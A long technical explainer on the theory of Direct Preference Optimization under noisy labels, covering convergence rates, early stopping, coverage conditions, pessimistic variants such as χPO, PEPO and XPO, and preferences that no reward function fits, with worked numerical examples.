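The first guided sampler is impractical because nobody knows the true rewards. The second uses the policy's own estimates, but it needs preference labels on pairs chosen during training, which a fixed dataset can't supply. Shi and colleagues also prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for uniform sampling. In an example with three responses, convergence near the optimum is no faster than linear for any step size up to twice theirs.

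These rates apply only to mild preferences. The guaranteed factor for uniform sampling is 2 − 8c, where c is the smallest slope of the logistic function reached during training. If the log-odds can exceed 1.76, which corresponds to an 85% preference, the factor can exceed 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true preference is stronger than 73%.

Other analyses also favour pairs with wide gaps. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives a smaller upper bound on the error when training samples more pairs that have a large margin and agree with the current policy, though a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that training is faster. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) studies updates on one pair at a time and finds that the best step size is inversely proportional to the logistic slope. All three analyses assume correct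 preference probabilities. Uniform flips shrink the log-odds of wide-gap pairs the most, so with noisy labels, favouring these pairs moves the policy faster towards the most distorted targets.

Convergence also depends on which responses are compared with each other. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proves that DPO converges linearly from finite samples for a policy that resembles a language model's output layer more than a table of independent parameters does. The bound depends on how evenly the prompt embeddings cover their space and on two properties of the comparison graph, in which each response is a node and each compared pair is an edge. These properties are the largest number of edges at any node and the algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and higher if it is well connected.

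A tabular policy with ten responses shows why. If the logistic slope is about the same on every pair, the curvature of the loss is proportional to the Laplacian of the comparison graph. The Laplacian's largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue, the algebraic connectivity, sets the speed of the slowest direction. The number of steps grows with the ratio of the two. That ratio is 40 if the comparisons form a chain, 10 if they form a star, with one response compared with each of the others, and 1 if all 45 pairs are compared. The chain and the star both use nine comparisons, but the star trains about four times as fast.

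The workshop paper also proves that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones, but it assumes realizability, meaning that the model can reproduce the preferences exactly. Label flips generally violate this assumption, as in the toy example with responses A, B and C.

### Mini-batch noise and label bias

In practice, training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of labels. This adds noise even if every label is correct, but smaller steps reduce it. Flipped labels also add a bias, which smaller steps do not change.

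Suppose a policy trains on one pair with p = 0.8 and 20% flips, drawing a fresh label at each step. With step size η, the log-odds u rise by η·σ(−u) if the label favours the better response and fall by η·σ(u) if it doesn't. They settle around 0.75, the log-odds of the noisy labels, and keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about √(η/2). That is 0.22 at η = 0.1, 0.07 at η = 0.01 and 0.02 at η = 0.001. Larger batches also reduce the fluctuations, since the variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. The correct log-odds are 1.39, so the policy settles 0.63 too low at every step size.

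A fixed dataset also introduces estimation error. With 100 labels on the pair, the dataset's minimiser is typically about 0.21 away from 0.75, and small steps only bring the policy closer to that minimiser. Collecting more labels reduces this error, but removing the bias requires a correction such as rDPO.

Shi and colleagues' results for noisy gradients cover only noise that averages to zero. Let ν be the typical size of the random error that each step adds to a response's implicit reward. If ν is below 1/576, both guided samplers reduce the root-mean-square error to at most 14ν after about log(1/ν) steps. For ν = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after six steps. To achieve this, the sampler that uses implicit rewards must sometimes reject pairs whose implicit log-odds exceed 1. They have no such guarantee for uniform sampling and leave a lower bound for it as an open problem.

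Their step size is large, so keeping ν this small requires very large batches. With only two responses, each step would need at least 330,000 informative labels. Flipped labels would also violate the assumption that the gradient estimates average to the clean gradient.

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, covers a harder optimisation problem. The paper studies training spread over many devices, each holding one user's preferences, and treats a response as a sequence of H choices, so the loss isn't convex. With one device and one update per round, the bound reduces to

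average squared slope ≤ 2·(starting loss − lowest loss)/(ηR) + 2ηLs²,

where R is the number of steps, L limits the curvature and s² is the variance of a mini-batch gradient. The first term falls as training continues. The second is the mini-batch noise, and it falls only if η does. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, both terms do too, so halving the average squared slope takes four times as many steps.

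Jiang's formulas for L and s² grow in proportion to the response length H, so longer responses require smaller steps. For a 100-token response with β = 0.1, independent tokens and features of unit size, L is 21 and s² is 4. With a step size of 0.0005, the noise term is 0.084. If the starting loss is 0.69, the first term takes 33,000 steps to fall to the same level.

The theorem assumes that mini-batch gradients are correct on average for the recorded data, which random draws guarantee even if some labels are flipped. It therefore gives a stationary point of the noisy loss but does not show how far that point is from a stationary point of the clean loss. With several users, the general bound has an extra term for disagreement between them, which smaller steps also reduce.

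Jiang tested the predictions with DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and five simulated users with 120 pairs each. The slope remaining after 80 rounds fell from 0.56 when one user took part per round to 0.10 when all five did, which Jiang attributes to lower gradient noise. But in another test, the slope ended at 0.87 with one local step per round and 0.04 with six, so the shorter runs had not finished training. This makes it hard to tell a noise floor from unfinished training.

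### What does early stopping change?

Developers usually fine-tune a language model for a few passes over the data and stop well before the loss reaches its minimum. This can help when labels are noisy, because flipped labels do the least damage early in training.

At the start of DPO training, every label has the same weight in the gradient, ½. If each label flips with probability ε < ½, the average first gradient step points in the same direction as on clean labels but is 1−2ε times as long. As the policy learns the common pattern, the correct labels lose weight and the flipped ones gain it. When the margin u reaches 3 in the correct direction, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped one 0.95.

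In an example with 1,000 pairs, 20% of the labels are flipped, and the correct label always favours the response with more of some feature, such as clarity. The policy has one clarity parameter shared by all pairs and one parameter specific to each pair. With β and the step size both equal to 1, the clarity parameter reaches 1.38 after 30 steps, and the policy ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly, including those with flipped labels. The pair-specific parameters have hardly moved, because each depends on a single label out of 1,000. After about 2,400 steps, they have moved far enough for the policy to start ranking the flipped pairs as labelled. A policy stopped between these two points therefore ranks more of the training pairs correctly than one trained until the loss approaches zero.

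Im and Li prove a theorem about this early phase that covers DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βh)). They represent each of N prompts by the model's last hidden state, a d-dimensional vector scaled to length 1. Half the prompts cluster around one direction and half around another, at an angle of 2φ to the first. Both clusters follow the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a bell curve. Here k is the distribution's concentration parameter divided by d/2, so a higher k means tighter clusters.

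Every prompt has the same two possible responses, each a single token. The correct label favours one token in the first cluster and the other in the second, and each label is then flipped with probability ε. The proof assumes that only the model's output layer is trained, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) applies the same technique to data with many pairs of clusters.

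Suppose that N is at least 25 and d at least 64, that the clusters are far enough apart, and that training stops before a set time. If

ε ≤ ½ − C·((2+k)/k)·√(log N/N),

then with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the share of new prompts on which the policy ranks the two tokens wrongly is at most

C′·exp(−d·k²/(5(2+k))).

C depends on the clusters and the stopping time, and C′ is an unspecified constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the error bound, so under these conditions a noisier dataset has the same guarantee as a clean one until ε reaches the limit. The tightness of the clusters has a large effect on the exponential, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for k = 1 but 0.47 for k = 1/8 when d = 512.

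The proof analyses the first gradient step, which points along the difference between the average prompts of the two labelled groups. Label flips multiply that difference by 1−2ε, and sampling error adds a random term of order √(log N/N). The direction stays accurate as long as 1−2ε is much larger than √(log N/N), so N must grow by at least the familiar factor of 1/(1−2ε)². The time limit then keeps later steps from turning the decision boundary far from this direction.

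Im and Li prove a matching result for ω-uncertain labels, with a correction of order 1/d. If flip rates differ between prompts, they expect the theorem to hold with the average rate. That seems safe to assume only when the rates are unrelated to the features, because flips concentrated on one side of a cluster would change the direction of the difference between the averages.

The constants put the formal theorem far from practice. C is 3/2 + 16/B², where

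B = k/(5(k+2)) − cos φ − 2√δ

must be positive and δ limits how far the boundary may turn. The first term of B is always below 1/5, so cos φ must be too, and the clusters must be more than 157 degrees apart. The theorem also requires tan φ ≤ √(log N), which together with this angle means at least 26 billion labels. That second condition only tidies up a small term in the proof, so a more careful argument might remove it. Even without it, C is above 400, and the permitted flip rate stays below zero until N passes about 10 million.

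The limit on training time is just as strict. Since B must be positive, δ is below 0.01, so for DPO the log-odds on any prompt can move by only about 0.01 before the guarantee ends. This moves the predicted preference from 50% to at most 50.3%. That is enough to rank responses well, because ranking depends only on the sign of h, but the policy's behaviour has barely changed by then. The theorem therefore doesn't cover expected reward, which depends on the size of the margins, or what happens if training continues to convergence. It also doesn't cover responses longer than one token, where the margin adds up contributions from many positions in different contexts.

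### Experiments with early stopping

Im and Li first tested the theorem's predictions in simulation, using a linear model, 512 dimensions and 200 to 2,000 prompts. DPO, IPO and SLiC stayed accurate at higher flip rates when clusters were tighter or there was more data. As the flip rate ε approached 50%, accuracy fell roughly linearly towards chance. The theorem's second part predicts this shape. Reversing every label reverses the trained model, so the expected errors at flip rates ε and 1−ε add up to one, and the error curve has an inflection point at ε = 50%.

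Im and Li then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes with each of the three losses, and averaged the results over 10 runs. They used Anthropic's model-written evaluations, which are statements that a model with a certain trait would or wouldn't agree with. They chose this dataset because its labels are cleaner than HH-RLHF's, and flipped between 0% and 50% of them. They measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups of statements, which was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents who cannot communicate) and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". As the flip rate rose, accuracy on held-out statements soon began to fall almost linearly for the second trait, but held up longer for the first.

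These runs match the theorem's trends but don't meet its conditions. The embeddings had an average length of 140, so even the better-separated groups were only about 8 degrees apart, but the theorem requires 157. A component shared by all the embeddings could explain the small angle. It would largely cancel in the difference between the two averages, which might be why the trends hold anyway. Two passes of full training also go well beyond the theorem's time limit.

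Separation depends on the model as well as the dataset. On the safety trait, it was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. Models with higher separation were also more robust to flipped labels, but they differ in size and training too, so separation may not be the cause of that robustness. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-aware method when it is low.

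## Why can a policy that predicts preferences well still give poor responses?

Most of the guarantees so far limit error on responses like those in the dataset, but reward depends on the responses the trained policy generates. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) states that DPO has no theoretical guarantee on how much a lower loss raises expected reward. Such a guarantee requires a coverage condition, like the feature coverage that rDPO's theorem assumes.

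*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found the same problem in experiments with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model trained on pairs of plans for everyday tasks, one written by a person and one by a larger model. On new pairs of this kind, the DPO policy agreed with an AI rater 94% of the time. When GPT-4's plans replaced the person's, agreement fell to 62%. The theory of coverage addresses this kind of fall, where the policy's scores are wrong on unfamiliar responses. cDPO had the best average accuracy across such tests, but its own plans beat GPT-4's only 36% of the time, compared with 66% for DPO. The paper attributes this to cDPO fitting the preference probabilities closely, which can leave the highest probability on a poor response that was common in the data.

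### What one flipped label can do

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a clear answer with a true score of 1, a vague one with a score of 0 and a fabricated one with a score of −2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. If it generates the responses for the dataset, only 4% of the pairs of different responses include the fabricated answer. A small dataset might have 30 comparisons of the clear and vague answers, with the clear one preferred in 22, and one comparison of the vague and fabricated answers.

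On that last pair, 88% of annotators would choose the vague answer over the fabricated one. If 20% of labels flip, the chance that the recorded label favours the fabricated answer rises from 12% to 27%. Suppose the pair has one label, and a flip makes it favour the fabricated answer. The loss on that label keeps falling as the log-odds for the fabricated answer grow, so assume training stops when they reach 3. The fitted scores are then 1.01 for the clear answer, 0 for the vague one and 3 for the fabricated one.

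With β = 0.5, a tabular DPO policy with these scores gives the fabricated answer 49% of the time, up from 1%. Its average true score is −0.52, compared with 0.48 for the reference policy. If that one pair had been labeled correctly, the average would have been 0.88.

Yet this policy ranks 96% of new response pairs from the reference policy the way most annotators would. Its score for the fabricated answer is off by 5. This adds only 0.25 to the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses, where the fabricated answer is rare, but 12 over the trained policy's own responses, where it is much more common.

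### Coverage of every policy, or only of the best one

To connect these two averages, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the coverage coefficient

C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over prompts x and responses y from π.

This is the same average ratio as before, with π_ref as the source of the data. A low value means good coverage. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

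average error on π's responses ≤ √( C(π) × mean squared error on π_ref's responses ).

For the misled policy, C(π) is 24, so the bound is 2.46. The actual average error is 2.44.

All-policy coverage, called global coverage earlier, is the maximum of C(π) over the policy class. Best-policy coverage, or partial coverage, is C(π*), where π* is the policy with the highest expected reward. In the example, π* always gives the clear answer and has a coefficient of 1/0.495 = 2.02. A policy that always gives the fabricated answer has a coefficient of 100. The dataset covers π* well enough to learn about it, but not every policy that training might produce.

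DPO's standard analysis needs all-policy coverage because it has to limit the error in the fitted scores on the learned policy's responses as well as on π*'s. Leaving the penalty aside, the learned policy does at least as well as π* under the fitted scores, so it can actually be worse only if those scores are too low on π*'s responses or too high on its own. Best-policy coverage limits the error on π*'s responses, but the error on the learned policy's responses depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. Because the labels, including any flipped ones, determine which policy training produces, the analysis has to allow for the worst coefficient in the policy class.

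The KL penalty doesn't solve this, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Moving all the probability to the fabricated answer incurs a penalty of β·log 100, or about 4.6β, while the coverage coefficient rises to 100. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by a factor of order e^(R/β), which is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

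Researchers call the resulting failure over-optimisation. The policy keeps improving by its own fitted scores while its true quality falls. A larger β reduces over-optimisation, but also reduces how much the policy can learn from correct labels.

### χPO: a penalty that grows with the ratio

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning theory is pessimism, which means marking down responses whose scores are uncertain. Earlier pessimistic algorithms computed confidence sets for the reward and then optimised against the worst case, which Viano and colleagues consider impractical for language models. Huang and colleagues get a similar effect by changing one function in the DPO loss. DPO's implicit reward is β·log(ratio), where the ratio is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) it is

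β·(ratio + log(ratio)),

and the loss is otherwise the same, except that χPO clips the difference between two implicit rewards to between −2R and 2R.

This link function comes from adding a χ² divergence penalty to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The χ² divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so the objective directly penalises poor coverage. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because deriving a DPO-style loss requires nonzero probabilities, which the KL penalty ensures.

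When the ratio is above 1, the optimal probability now grows roughly in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. The largest possible ratio is on the order of 1 + R/β, which is 11 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The table shows the average true score of the policy that each method produces from the example's fitted scores. The reference policy's average is 0.48.

| β | DPO, flipped label | DPO, correct label | χPO, flipped label | χPO, correct label |
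|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

With β = 0.5, χPO gives the fabricated answer 4% of the time, compared with DPO's 49%, but it also gains less when the label is correct. The choice of β still matters, because at β = 0.1 χPO gives the fabricated answer 19% of the time and ends up slightly worse than the reference policy.

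The main step of the proof takes one line of algebra. Let e be the mean squared error of the fitted scores on the reference policy's responses. The troublesome term in DPO's analysis is the error on the learned policy's own responses, which is at most √(C(π)·e), and

√(C(π)·e) ≤ (β/2)·C(π) + e/(2β).

The χ² penalty already charges the learned policy (β/2)·C(π), so that part cancels. What remains is e/(2β), which doesn't depend on the learned policy's coverage. A small β makes this remainder large, and a large β makes the policy too cautious. With the best choice of β, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ and up to a constant factor,

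suboptimality gap ≤ V·e^(2R)·√( C(π*)·log(|Π|/δ)/n ).

|Π| is the number of policies in the class. For a log-linear class, log|Π| is roughly the number of parameters. V is an upper bound on the differences between implicit rewards. The gap is measured in true reward, without a penalty, and π* can be any comparison policy.

The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in each pair, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model without added flips, that the policy class contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty, and that training finds the exact minimiser. The best β depends on C(π*), which is unknown in practice. When β is chosen without knowing C(π*), the bound contains C(π*) instead of √C(π*).

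If R = 1, V = 2, log(|Π|/δ) = 13 and the constant factor is 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 570,000 labels when the coefficient is 2.02 and 28 million when it is 100. The factor e^(2R) remains a serious limitation because the number of labels is proportional to its square, e^(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 and 163,000 for R = 3.

### A case where DPO fails at every β

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO fails and χPO succeeds, because a bound that requires all-policy coverage doesn't prove that DPO requires it. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth ½, with probability ½. A good response worth 1 and a bad response worth 0 each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a fourth response, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. The learner considers only two sets of scores, the true set and one that swaps the scores of the good and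 bad responses.

There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both sets of scores then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong set. If it does, DPO with β = 1/(2 log n), which is 0.07 for 1,000 comparisons, gives the bad response about as much probability as the safe one. The policy's average score is then about 0.25, while always giving the safe response would score 0.5. A smaller β makes the bad response even more likely. χPO with β of order 1/√n gives the bad response a probability of at most order 1/√n.

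A larger β would prevent DPO's failure on this prompt, so the full construction adds a second prompt, on which a β that large keeps the policy too close to the reference and loses reward of order 1/log n. DPO's gap is therefore at least of order 1/log n for every β, while χPO's is of order 1/√n. Halving 1/√n takes four times as many labels, but halving 1/log n takes the square of the original number, such as a million labels instead of a thousand.

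This is a worst case, in which the rare responses become rarer as n grows and the learner breaks the tie the wrong way. DPO with an added fine-tuning term (DPO+SFT) also fails on this construction. Earlier papers had proved that DPO+SFT is pessimistic when the reward class is convex, but neural networks don't satisfy that condition.

Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts.

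| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row uses a standard DPO setting, where the difference is within the margin of error. χPO was much more robust to a small β and long training, but its best result was hardly better than DPO's best.

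### When the data's source is unknown

χPO measures coverage against the reference policy, so its theorem needs that policy to have written the responses. Developers often use responses from other models instead. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from GPT-4 and other systems whose probabilities outsiders cannot look up.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace the explicit penalty with disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, works in three steps:

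1. Split the comparisons into L equal parts.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a DPO loss that slightly lowers the estimated margins.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to the lowest value that any of the L policies assigns it, after a correction that puts their scores on a common scale.

A response needs support from all L policies to become likely. In the example, the flipped label would be in only one part of the data, so the other policies' data would contain no evidence for the fabricated answer. If training left that answer's score unchanged in those policies, taking the minimum would cancel the boost from the policy trained on the flipped label.

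For rewards between 0 and R, with N comparisons, |X| prompts and |A| possible responses, the bound on the gap in KL-penalised reward is, up to logarithmic factors and powers of R,

√( C(π*)·e^R·|X|·|A|²/N ),

where C(π*) now measures coverage by whatever distribution produced the data. PEPO does not need to know that distribution or C(π*). When β is large, a second bound applies that shrinks as 1/N, but it uses the largest single probability ratio in place of the average one. The exponential factor in the number of labels is e^R, or 20 for R = 3, where χPO's is 163,000.

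But the theorem covers only tabular policies, and the factor |A|² makes it useless for real text. |A| is the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The theorem also requires at least 3.5·log(|X|·|A|²/δ) policies. With one prompt, three responses and a 5% chance of failure, that means 19 policies, each trained on a nineteenth of the data. Like χPO's theorem, it assumes Bradley-Terry labels without added flips.

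PEPO also doesn't produce a single trained model. To sample exactly from the combined policy, it draws a response from one of the L policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so sampling takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend PEPO only as the last stage of training.

Barla and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a faster approximation, which takes the minimum token by token, and with small values of L. After training on UltraFeedback, PEPO's best win rate against the initial model was 76% for Llama-3.1-8B and 87% for Mistral-7B, compared with 71% and 83% for χPO. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then fell sharply. Stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss picked a worse checkpoint than the best one, which is expected if that loss measures error on the dataset's responses rather than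 the policy's own. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have this guarantee for general policy classes when the data's source is unknown.

### Collecting new comparisons during training

If annotators can label new responses during training, their labels correct some errors. A policy that gives the fabricated answer half the time will soon generate more comparisons that include it. Even if 20% of labels are flipped, at least 73% of the labels on those comparisons would favour the better response.

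The opposite error is harder to correct. If the policy almost never gives an excellent response, new comparisons won't reveal that response's quality. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proves that online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, gets a label and retrains, can get stuck this way. For any β below 0.18, the paper constructs a problem with only two responses. With constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best KL-penalised reward. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The same proof covers DPO on a fixed dataset.

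Their algorithm, XPO, makes two changes. Each new pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The loss also gets an extra term,

α × (sum of log π(y|x) over the responses sampled from the reference policy).

Minimising this term shifts probability from the reference policy's usual responses to others that the data have not yet ruled out. DPO+SFT adds a similar term with the opposite sign, because unfamiliar responses are a risk when the dataset is fixed but worth investigating when new data can be collected.

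XPO's bound replaces coverage by the reference policy with coverability,

C_cov = the smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where the largest ratio is over every policy in the class and every response. This is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide, whether or not anyone has it. In the example it is 3, from a dataset that samples the three responses equally. All-policy coverage by the reference policy was 100. After T rounds with one comparison each, the gap in KL-penalised reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

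(V+R)·e^(2R)·√( C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T ).

V means something slightly different here, since V/β caps the logarithm of every probability ratio. The guarantee requires that the policy class contain the optimal KL-penalised policy, that the labels follow Bradley-Terry without added flips, and that each round minimise its loss exactly. Exact minimisation is difficult because the extra term makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to get harder as β shrinks. The guarantee applies to the best policy from any round, which they suggest finding with validation data.

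### Adding label flips

The theorems for χPO, PEPO and XPO all assume that the recorded labels follow the true preference probabilities. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, extend χPO to corrupted labels by changing its loss. Code each label as +1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 if the second. If labels flip at a rate ε, their average is 1−2ε times the correct one, so dividing each label by 1−2ε removes the bias. Square χPO then minimises

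(2σ(u) − 1 − label/(1−2ε))²,

where u is the clipped difference between the two χPO implicit rewards. A squared loss on probabilities is smallest at the average label, which is now correct. Without added flips, the loss on any one label is also bounded, unlike the logistic loss.

The theorem also allows Huber corruption, in which each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution that can differ from pair to pair. If the corruption happens before the random flips, then up to a constant factor

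suboptimality gap ≤ e^(2R)·(V/R)·√C(π*) · [ √(log(|Π|/δ)/n)/(1−2ε) + √α ].

When labels flip at a known uniform rate ε, α is zero and the number of labels needed grows by the usual factor of 1/(1−2ε)². The bound still requires coverage of only the best policy, whereas rDPO requires coverage of the whole policy class. For neural policies, the bound has no constant error, but it assumes exact minimisation of a non-convex loss.

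With arbitrary corruption, the bound on the gap has a floor that more data will not lower. In the example, with R = V = 1, this floor is 10.5√α, which exceeds the whole range of rewards once α passes 0.9%. An unknown uniform flip rate ε counts as Huber corruption with α = ε, so the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic noise levels unless the developer knows the rate. Zhou and colleagues believe that a finer analysis could make the floor proportional to α instead of √α. With the same factor of 10.5, that would lower it from 2.3 to 0.5 at α = 5%.

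*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) allows a different amount of corruption on each pair by adding a separate noise term to the pair's log-odds. It estimates these terms jointly with the reward and penalizes the noise. A large noise term can account for a label that contradicts many others. The paper adds pessimism because this estimate alone tends to overfit limited data. The noise terms can't correct the fabricated answer's flipped label, because it is the only label on that answer and nothing in the data contradicts it. Only the pessimism keeps the answer's probability low.

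## What happens when no reward function fits the preferences?

The theorems for rDPO, χPO, PEPO and XPO all assume that a reward function generates the true preferences. DPO makes the same assumption, because it predicts every preference from the difference between two implicit rewards. If no reward function fits, even the best DPO policy mispredicts some preferences, however many labels it trains on.

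### Score differences must add up

For any three scores, (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0, so under Bradley-Terry the preference log-odds around any cycle of three responses must sum to zero.

A cycle breaks this rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of labels. Each log-odds is 0.69, so the sum is 2.08. Three equal groups of annotators who always follow the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, respectively, would produce these labels. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, DPO's loss is lowest when all three responses have the same implicit reward, which means predicting 50% on every pair.

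Preferences can also break the rule without a cycle. Suppose X beats Y in 73% of labels and Y beats Z in 73%. Both log-odds are about 1, so the scores imply that X beats Z in 88%. If X beats Z in only 73%, the majority still ranks the responses X, Y, Z, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so no scores fit all three pairs. IPO doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, but its margin for X over Z must still equal the sum of its margins for X over Y and Y over Z.

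### Triangle-curl and its bounds

Wills and colleagues measure how badly preferences break the rule. Let f(y,y′) be the true log-odds that annotators prefer y to y′. The triangle-curl is

T = average of [f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁)]²

over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the pairs. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. In the cycle example with equally likely responses, T is 0.96, because 22% of draws contain three different responses and the other draws contribute nothing.

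For a given class of score functions, the lowest achievable excess loss satisfies

lowest excess loss ≤ A/8 + T/24,

where A is the mean squared error with which the class can approximate the best possible score differences. If all true and predicted probabilities also lie between δ and 1−δ, then

lowest excess loss ≥ δ²T/6.

The proof starts with the scores that fit the log-odds best in squared error. Each response's score is its average log-odds against the others. Around a triangle, the errors on the three pairs add up to the violation. These errors are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error per pair is T/3. The excess loss is about half the squared error times the curvature of the logistic loss. This curvature is at most ¼ and, within the permitted range, at least δ², which gives the two bounds.

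For the cycle, T/24 is 0.040, the exact excess loss is 0.038, and the lower bound with δ = 0.3 is 0.014. The lower bound is much looser when preferences are strong. With a large network, the upper bound is 1/(4δ²) times the lower bound, or 100 times at δ = 0.05 and 2,500 times at δ = 0.01.

The finite-sample bound from the first section combines these approximation terms with the cost of learning from n labels. Without its optimisation term, it is

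C·(LN)^(−4s/D) + T/24 + 8·R_n + 2M·√(log(2/α)/(2n)).

L and N set the network's depth and width, and D is the dimension of its input. s, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the best scores are. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely networks of this size can match random labels. C is a constant, and α and M are the same as in the first section.

| Term | Effect of a larger network | Effect of more labels |
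|---|---|---|
| C·(LN)^(−4s/D) | shrinks | none |
| T/24 | none | none |
| 8·R_n | can grow | shrinks |
| 2M·√(log(2/α)/(2n)) | none | shrinks |

The network term shrinks very slowly when the input has many dimensions. With D = 100 and s = 1, LN must grow by a factor of 33 million to halve it. The theorem also assumes that no preference is unanimous, since unanimity would make the log-odds infinite.

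By the inequality in the first section, an excess loss of 0.04 guarantees only that accuracy is within 28 percentage points of the best possible. But the lower bound on loss does not mean that accuracy must fall short, because accuracy depends only on which response the policy favours. In the X, Y, Z example, the best-fitting scores rank all three pairs correctly.

Wills and colleagues also caution that this accuracy doesn't measure response quality, since both responses in a pair can lose probability. When no reward function fits the preferences, the suboptimality gap is undefined until someone decides what the policy should maximise.

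Nobody has reported the triangle-curl of a real preference dataset. Wills and colleagues leave a method for estimating it to future work. It can't be measured directly in a dataset with one pair per prompt, because such a dataset contains no triangles.

### Uniform flips are enough to cause it

Random label flips can create triangle-curl where the true preferences have none. In the toy example with scores 0, 1 and 2, flipping 20% of labels gives log-odds of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99, so the sum around the triangle is about 0.15 instead of 0. The formula from Wills and colleagues applies directly here, though they do not make this calculation.

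The damage in this case is small, and the ranking stays correct. If the three responses are equally likely, T is 0.005 and the lowest excess loss is 0.0002. The best scores miss each noisy log-odds by about 0.05, while the label flips have already moved those log-odds 0.43 to 1.01 from their true values.

Stronger preferences make the mismatch larger. Flipping 20% of labels caps every pair's log-odds at 1.39, so if neighbouring scores are 5 apart, the log-odds fall to 1.36, 1.36 and 1.39. The sum is 1.34, and the lowest excess loss is 0.011. rDPO removes both this mismatch and the bias if it is given the correct flip rate.

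### What does training converge to instead?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result concerns statistical convergence and holds whether or not the preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

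An experiment with 16 items and a small neural network used one set of preferences that followed Bradley-Terry and another that did not but had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The experiment trained reward models rather than DPO policies, but the loss has the same form.

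Pukdee and colleagues also show that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are independent draws, for example from a strong and a weak model. A dataset whose winners are edited losers violates this condition. The violation suggests a possible misfit but doesn't prove one, because Bradley-Terry preferences can also arise without independence.

### A policy class too small for the true reward

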